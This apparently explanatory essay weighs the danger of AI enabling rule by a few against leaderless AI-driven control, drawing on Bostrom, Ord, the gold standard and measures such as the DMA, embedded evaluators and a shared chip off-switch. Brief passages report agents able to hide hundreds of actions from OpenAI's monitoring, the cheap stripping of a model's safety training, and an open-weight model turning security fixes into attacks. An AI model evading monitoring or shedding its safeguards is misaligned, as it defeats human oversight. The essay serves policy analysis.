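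*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. In the lake example, whether it improves depends on the price of the filter. If a farmer cares about each dollar another farmer loses as much as 5 cents of his own, a filter is worth about $51 to him, so he would pay $50 for it but not $300. The farmers would do better to use their goodwill to set up a lake authority that fined polluters $300 a month, but competing countries have no such authority above them.

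Alexander also imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule or speaks against them. All the citizens hate the rules, but each obeys because she expects the others to enforce them. Alexander admits that the example is contrived. The rules work much like Bostrom's moral code, because each person's behaviour gives the others a reason to comply. The difference is that the shocks achieve nothing, and the citizens have no safe way to agree on something better.

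### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

The philosopher Toby Ord sorts permanent dystopias in *The Precipice* (2020) by who wants them. In an *enforced* dystopia, a small group imposes a world that most people don't want, as the Party does in Orwell's *1984*. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants the result, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In a *desired* dystopia, people choose a world that is much worse than they realise, as they might if they replaced themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

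Control without a ruler would normally be an undesired dystopia. Bostrom's bad singletons are mostly enforced dystopias, although a world republic could vote for a desired one. The three kinds can turn into one another. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, people might come to approve of an arrangement their grandparents had hated, and nobody would then try to end it.

### What usually ends a regime?

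Dictatorships have always ended eventually, most often because people inside the regime turned against the leader. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as generals and ministers removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings brought down 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16.

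A regime can outlive its leader. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A leader's death matters more over several generations, because each successor may want something different. The Soviet Union lasted 38 years after Stalin's death, but under Mikhail Gorbachev it gave up much of what Stalin had built.

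AI could weaken several of these threats. Software does not age, so an AI ruler, or an AI that enforced a dead ruler's wishes, could keep the same aims for centuries. Replacing generals and soldiers with loyal machines would remove the most common cause in Svolik's data, and automated surveillance could stop some uprisings before they began.

Foreign rivals are different because they can have AI too. Bostrom lists several ways other countries limit the damage a bad government can do. They may overtake it economically or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, and those who stay may copy a foreign example. AI alone would not remove any of these checks, but a world government would face none of them.

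Economic failure would then be less dangerous to the regime as well. Soviet leaders could see that the West was richer, and they had to pay for an army that could match the West's. A world government could let living standards stagnate without falling behind anyone. It would still need electricity, working machines and food for any workers it relied on.

### How could AI preserve a set of values?

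Lock-in is a state of society that has become practically impossible to reverse. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel defines it more narrowly, treating values as locked in if there is a singleton that is run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) and whose values don't change over time. AGI is AI that can do any mental work a person can.

For years the idea had little detailed argument behind it. Holden Karnofsky had claimed that this could be the most important century in history, partly because societies might become stable for billions of years. He admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman gave a much fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022).

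They begin with the fact that digital information can last much longer than paper or human memory. Suppose a computer stores one digit of a file in three places, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing during a year. At the end of the year, the computer compares the copies and corrects any that disagrees with the other two. It keeps a wrong digit only if at least two copies have changed:

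chance of error = 3p² − 2p³

If each copy has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance that most of three copies fail is about one in 330,000. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million. A few more copies could keep a file intact for an extremely long time if the copies fail independently. But a flaw in the program that compares them could ruin them all at once, much as a flaw shared by three copies of an Amazon program caused the outage of October 2025.

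People can come to interpret a text differently even when its wording is preserved, as happens with old constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest preserving minds as well. A digital mind, such as a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain, could answer questions about what the founders would have wanted. Resetting it to its original state after each answer would prevent centuries of experience from changing its opinions. Other AI systems could then carry out the founders' wishes and check one another for signs of departing from them.

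Finnveden and two colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The world's main economic and military powers would have to set it up, or at least be unable to resist it, and people would have to know how to build AGI that reliably does what they intend. The researchers argue that lock-in would be technically feasible, but do not claim that anyone will choose it.

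No human institution has lasted even 10,000 years, so an argument about millions of years must rely on known causes of failure, and an unknown cause could make it wrong. But even an unwanted regime that lasted 200 years would be worrying, because it would be permanent for everyone alive today.

### Which steps need somebody in charge?

Some of this would also work in a world without a ruler. A thousand companies could each keep backups of their software in several countries without needing a plan for the whole world, and a flood or fire in one place would not end the arrangement. None of their AI systems would grow old or retire.

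Other steps need an agency that can act for the whole system. It has to choose the values to preserve, decide which digital mind has the final word, order repairs when the institution drifts from its purpose, and keep newcomers from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Finnveden and colleagues' institution could do all this, but competing companies have no common set of values to return to.

Error correction could protect the files inside each company and preserve the company's aims perfectly. The world could still change, because ruthless companies could outgrow careful ones and alter the mix of companies.

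The case for permanent values therefore does not apply to a world without a ruler, but people's inability to steer such a world could last. In Bostrom's evolutionary world, the dominant kinds of mind might change every decade, but nobody could ever halt the competition. This would not be lock-in under Riedel's definition, because the world has neither a singleton nor stable values. *What is lock-in?* gives a broader definition that would include it, covering any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time.

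### A system without a head

A system without a ruler is hard to overthrow because it has no capital city to capture and nobody to arrest or bargain with. If one company withdraws, others can replace it, as in Critch's production web. Reformers would therefore have to change many participants' behaviour at about the same time, though each participant would have a reason to wait for the others to go first.

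But nobody is responsible for defending the arrangement either. A dictator who sees a rebellion coming can buy off one group and imprison another, and a singleton could prepare for a danger a century away. Competing companies will each protect their own property, but they may ignore a threat to the whole arrangement, as the fish farmers ignored the lake.

A system that people uphold only because they expect others to uphold it can also collapse without much warning. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join after seeing one rioter, a third after seeing two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. Everybody ends up rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, the first person riots alone, even though the crowd is almost the same.

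In Alexander's country, a few brave citizens might likewise end the shocks within a day or die for nothing, and an observer could not predict which. The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Automated enforcement could prevent such a collapse, because a program would keep punishing rule-breakers even when others refused. But it might fail everywhere at once if all the enforcers ran the same faulty model.

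States could also attack the system physically by cutting off its electricity and chips. A large country could shut off the system's power within its borders and go back to human work, if its people still knew how to do the work and the country could survive being poorer and perhaps weaker than its neighbours. It would then give other countries the kind of foreign example that Bostrom considers very useful for reform. A worldwide dictatorship would rule out such examples, but they remain possible in a world of competing countries unless competition has made them all much the same.

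A leaderless arrangement could also end with one party taking control. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, and suggests that a breakthrough in AI could give one agency a decisive lead. The trend is weak evidence, since many empires have broken up, and Bostrom notes that encryption may make some kinds of singleton harder to create. But if he is right, control without a ruler would probably be temporary.

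### Markets and the gold standard

Some worldwide constraints already exist that no ruler imposed. On 23 September 2022 the British government of Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Without anyone organising them, investors sold British government bonds, and within days the interest rate on 30-year debt had risen by more than a percentage point. The government dropped most of the cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. But the Bank of England calmed the market by buying bonds, so a public body could soften the pressure, though it could not abolish the world's bond markets.

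The gold standard constrained governments more strictly. Each member country promised to exchange its money for a fixed weight of gold, about 7.3 grams for a British pound. If Britain bought more abroad than it earned there, foreigners could turn their pounds into gold and take it away. The Bank of England then had to raise interest rates to attract money back. Higher rates discouraged borrowing and spending at home, so businesses cut wages and jobs.

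No treaty created the gold standard. Britain had long used gold, Germany adopted it in the early 1870s, and other countries followed because sharing a standard with their trading partners made trade and foreign loans cheaper. This network effect made staying out expensive. Some people tried to change the system. William Jennings Bryan ran for US president in 1896 promising to base the currency on silver as well, which would have helped farmers in debt, but he lost.

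The First World War broke the system in 1914, when governments stopped exchanging money for gold so that they could pay for armies. They rebuilt it in the 1920s, and Britain returned in 1925 at the pre-war rate, which made its exports too expensive. In the Great Depression, countries that were losing gold were supposed to raise interest rates, even as millions of their people lost their jobs. In the summer of 1931 a banking crisis spread from Austria to Germany and then to Britain, where the Bank of England was losing gold quickly. Britain left the gold standard on 21 September.

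A Labour government had fallen a month earlier while trying to save the pound, and one of its former ministers reportedly complained that nobody had told them they could do this. Sweden, Norway and Denmark left within days. The United States followed in 1933 and France in 1936. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs later compared ten European countries and found that those that had left early generally recovered sooner. (A looser link between currencies and gold, through the dollar, lasted from the 1940s until 1971.)

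Each government could take its own country off the gold standard, so the standard was never fully control without a ruler. No single government could end it for everyone, but enough countries left that it ended within five years. Leaving was easier because each country still had its own currency and a central bank that knew how to manage it. A country that had handed the work of its human-run offices to AI and then closed them would find it much harder to leave an AI-run system.

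Eichengreen also gives a political reason why the gold standard was sturdier before 1914 than after the war. Many workers could not vote then and unions were weak, so central banks could protect their gold even if it meant unemployment. By the 1920s more workers could vote, and investors began to doubt that governments would accept mass unemployment to protect their gold. Investors therefore moved their money out at the first sign of trouble. If he is right, the gold standard became fragile partly because governments had come to depend on ordinary people's support, and a similar system would be harder to break if AI had ended that dependence.

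## Can the same safeguards work against both dangers?

The independence that let countries leave the gold standard one at a time also protects people from despots, because nobody can easily take over thousands of companies and nearly two hundred governments at once. But it also means nobody can stop those companies and governments from competing in ways that harm everyone. The fish farmers on Alexander's lake need an authority that can fine polluters, but whoever controls that authority could use it to ruin a rival's farm.

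Guarding against both rule by a few and control without a ruler therefore involves a trade-off. Spreading AI widely weakens a would-be despot but adds competitors whom no one can restrain without central coordination, and somebody may capture the centre that does the coordinating. Some measures avoid this trade-off better than others.

### The Digital Markets Act

Competition authorities usually have to prove harm case by case, often years after it happened. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. By April 2026 it covered 23 services from seven companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

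Several of the rules make it easier to leave a gatekeeper. Apple and Google must show phone users a choice of browsers in random order. A European Commission staff paper repeats browser makers' claims that Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France, and that new users of a small browser called Aloha rose by 250%. A small browser can grow this fast and still have very few users.

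Messaging is a harder test because of its network effect. Meta must let other services exchange messages with WhatsApp, so that a newcomer can reach WhatsApp's users without persuading them to switch apps. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected in November 2025. Other services have expressed interest but haven't connected. The Commission decided against extending the rule to social networks for now, partly because its contractor found limited demand.

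Gatekeepers can also comply slowly. Apple received 102 requests for access to features of its operating systems between May and December 2025, and has released solutions for 22. Google had received 57 by March 2026 and released none. Epic Games reported that 65% of people who tried to install its rival app store on an iPhone gave up partway. Apple simplified the steps after pressure from the Commission, and the figure fell to 25%.

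The Commission has also imposed fines. In July 2026, for example, it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers direct customers to other, often cheaper, places to buy (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

A week earlier, the Commission had applied the DMA to AI. Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including some chatbots, from January 2027. By July 2027 it must also let Android users wake a rival assistant by voice and have it do things in other apps, such as book a taxi (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google has appealed, arguing that the orders would expose people's search histories and weaken Android's security (Hindustan Times, *Google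 Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*). Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* notes that the final Android order leaves Google some of the control that an earlier draft would have removed.

So far the DMA has reduced the gatekeepers' power a little. It could either reduce or increase the risk of control without a ruler. People who can easily change assistants are less likely to get stuck with one, but the Android order will also let more companies' agents act on people's phones. Those companies may then compete to make their agents do more without asking.

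### Open-weight models and defensive acceleration

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, publishing one strongly protects against a monopoly but makes unrestrained competition worse. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and three colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's models for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

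Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants to spread power while reducing this danger. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He argues that Switzerland's mountains helped its people govern themselves by making the country hard to conquer. Some inventions can do the same, such as an air filter in a school, which protects pupils from a virus no matter who released it and gives nobody power over them.

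Web encryption shows that this can work. In 2015 a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began offering websites free certificates. By its own account, the encrypted share of page visits rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in early 2020, which made spying on web traffic much harder. But a large part of the web now depends on Let's Encrypt. Nottingham warns that efforts to decentralise a function often just move the centre somewhere else.

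It is also hard to predict whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. For example, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox's published security fixes into attacks. And defensive technology does little about gradual disempowerment, because a company that replaces its staff with AI isn't attacking anyone.

### Pacing agreements and embedded evaluators

AI companies might all be willing to slow down if each could check that the others had. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. He proposed first letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then seeking agreements among companies and among governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

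A small trial had already shown that such access can be useful. From 21 July to 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

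The larger programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November gives evaluators less access than Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of four organisations taking part, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the evaluators can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

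Evaluators also need independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Employees must feel free to talk to evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

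Even an independent evaluator with full access might miss what many agents do together. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results get less reliable as tests move from one model to a group of agents. Evaluators are therefore better at informing the public about what one company is doing than at detecting control by many agents without a ruler.

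The companies have done much less about a common pace. In September several of them signed a voluntary document at the White House that covers monitoring and outside audits but does not limit how fast they may go. Competition law also generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. A government could grant an exemption, but the leading companies might then write rules that kept newcomers out, so an agreement that could slow a dangerous race could also strengthen the few companies leading it.

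### Who answers for an agent?

If the law always made a named person or company answerable for what an agent did, owners could not blame the machine. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

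A much larger test began in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and dozens of other incidents (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Liability is harder to apply when several systems cause harm together. But many legal systems let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, so a fisherman like Bart could sue either plant for the dead fish. That rule wouldn't help the warehouse worker, because none of the five employers broke a law by rejecting her. Liability also costs small companies more relative to their size. An insurance premium of $1 million a year would hardly matter to Google but might bankrupt a start-up.

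Victims also need to know whose agent harmed them. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers that could link to information about who runs them and what they have done before. An agent could sign its requests to websites much as Bitcoin users sign payments, and each website would check the signature against a public key published by the agent's operator. OpenAI and Cloudflare have begun to use such signatures, but Reid and colleagues still list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure.

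Identification would help a court stop thousands of agents with different owners. But if most websites turned away unsigned agents, whoever kept the list of approved keys could exclude a competitor or a dissident. Several registries in different countries would reduce this risk, as would identifiers that revealed the owner's name only when a court ordered it.

### Human veto and appeal in public decisions

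Since 2018, European law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that this right can cover a credit score if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. The same reasoning might help the warehouse worker if managers nearly always followed her scores.

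A human veto often works badly in practice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. One obstacle is time, since an official who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is seldom enough to find a mistake. A government can make the veto meaningful by giving officials more time and publishing how often they overrule the machine.

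Appeals have a better record. Robodebt ended because its victims could take the government to court and the court was independent. A right of appeal limits officials as well as machines, so it helps against both dangers, but appeals are slow and many people never make one.

### What do Kulveit and colleagues propose?

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to require human oversight of critical decisions and perhaps to restrict AI systems' ownership of property. They also suggest taxing the income that AI produces and spending the revenue on keeping people involved in the economy. To help voters keep up, they propose AI delegates that would faithfully argue for a person's interests.

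Most of these ideas are untested and carry risks of their own. A ban on AI-owned property would keep ownership with humans, but perhaps with very few of them. Taxes would make people more dependent on the state. A delegate could give ordinary citizens some of the advantages that rich people get from a staff of lawyers, unless one company supplied everybody's delegates and could influence what they said.

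### The measures compared

| Measure | Has anyone tried it? | Rule by a few | Control without a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability and competition law | Yes, in the EU | Reduces it a little | Mixed: easier to leave, but more competing agents |
| Open-weight release | Yes, widely | Reduces it | Worsens it, because nobody can recall a model |
| Defensive technology | Partly, as with web encryption | Reduces it | Little effect |
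| Embedded evaluators | Yes, on a small scale | Reduces it if they can publish | Little effect so far |
| Liability | Yes, in single cases | Mixed: restrains owners but favours large firms | Reduces it where a court can show fault |
| Human veto and appeal | Yes | Reduces it if courts are independent | Reduces it if reviewers have time |
| Agent identification | Early trials only | May worsen it through a single registry | Reduces it |
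| Agreements on pace | Proposed | May worsen it by protecting the leaders | Reduces it |
| Limits on AI ownership | Proposed | May worsen it by leaving a few human owners | Reduces it |
| AI taxes | Proposed | Mixed: spread income but strengthen the state | Mixed: support people without restoring their bargaining power |
| AI delegates | Proposed | Depends on who supplies them | Reduce it if they are faithful |

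### What does each side underrate?

People who want to spread AI as widely as possible tend to underrate misuse. Suppose one person in a million would start an epidemic if it were easy. If everyone had a tool that made it easy, about 8,000 people would use it, and a single success might be catastrophic. Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Dispersal also makes arms races harder to end, since three companies can negotiate a pause much more easily than three hundred.

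People who want central control tend to assume that whoever holds it will be trustworthy. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The plan depended above all on the Soviet Union's trust. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the authority, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

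Nottingham cites Nathan Schneider's point that a centre can help the public because people know where to direct their limited attention. This helps only if someone can act on what the public sees, and formal authority to act can prove weak in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

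The case for central control is strongest for tools that could let a few people kill millions, because even one failure would be unacceptable. It is much weaker for ordinary uses of AI, where mistakes do less harm and people can learn from the mistakes of others.

### A shared off-switch and its costs

An off-switch would restrain competition, and dividing the authority to use it would make it harder for any one group to capture. Buterin described one in *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), to consider if liability proved too weak. Large AI chips, though not those in home computers, would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. At least one body would have no military ties. Each signature would apply to all of these chips worldwide, so none of the bodies could switch off its enemies' machines and keep its own running. He suggested a pause could cut the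 world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

The number of keyholders who must agree matters a great deal. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of backing an abusive shutdown and a 20% chance of refusing to back a necessary one. If they decide independently, the chances are as follows.

| Who can order a shutdown | An abusive shutdown happens | A necessary shutdown fails |
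|---|---|---|
| A single keyholder, with no others | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 67% |

With these invented numbers, requiring three of the five keyholders is safer in both respects than trusting one. The advantage disappears if one government can give orders to three of them. Buterin's version makes a shutdown easier, because any one of its three bodies can cause it by withholding its signature. That body's own country would lose its AI too, which gives it a reason to be careful.

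The switch would be expensive even if nobody ever used it. Manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and let inspectors check them, and the millions of AI chips already in use would lack the new parts. Every country able to make advanced chips would have to join, since one that stayed out could sell unrestricted chips to everyone else. Requiring weekly permission would also add another system that can fail by accident, as the cloud services did.

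The largest cost would be keeping people who can do the work without the AI systems. An office that once had 1,000 people might manage with 100 and AI. If it kept another 200 who regularly did the work by hand, its payroll would be three times that of a competitor that didn't, so governments would probably have to require this or pay for it. The same 200 people would protect the office against a supplier that raised its prices and let it switch off a system it otherwise couldn't do without.

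Some organisations already accept trade-offs like this. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching its students to navigate by the stars, in case an enemy disabled satellite navigation. Most of the students will never need this skill, and they could have spent the time learning something else.
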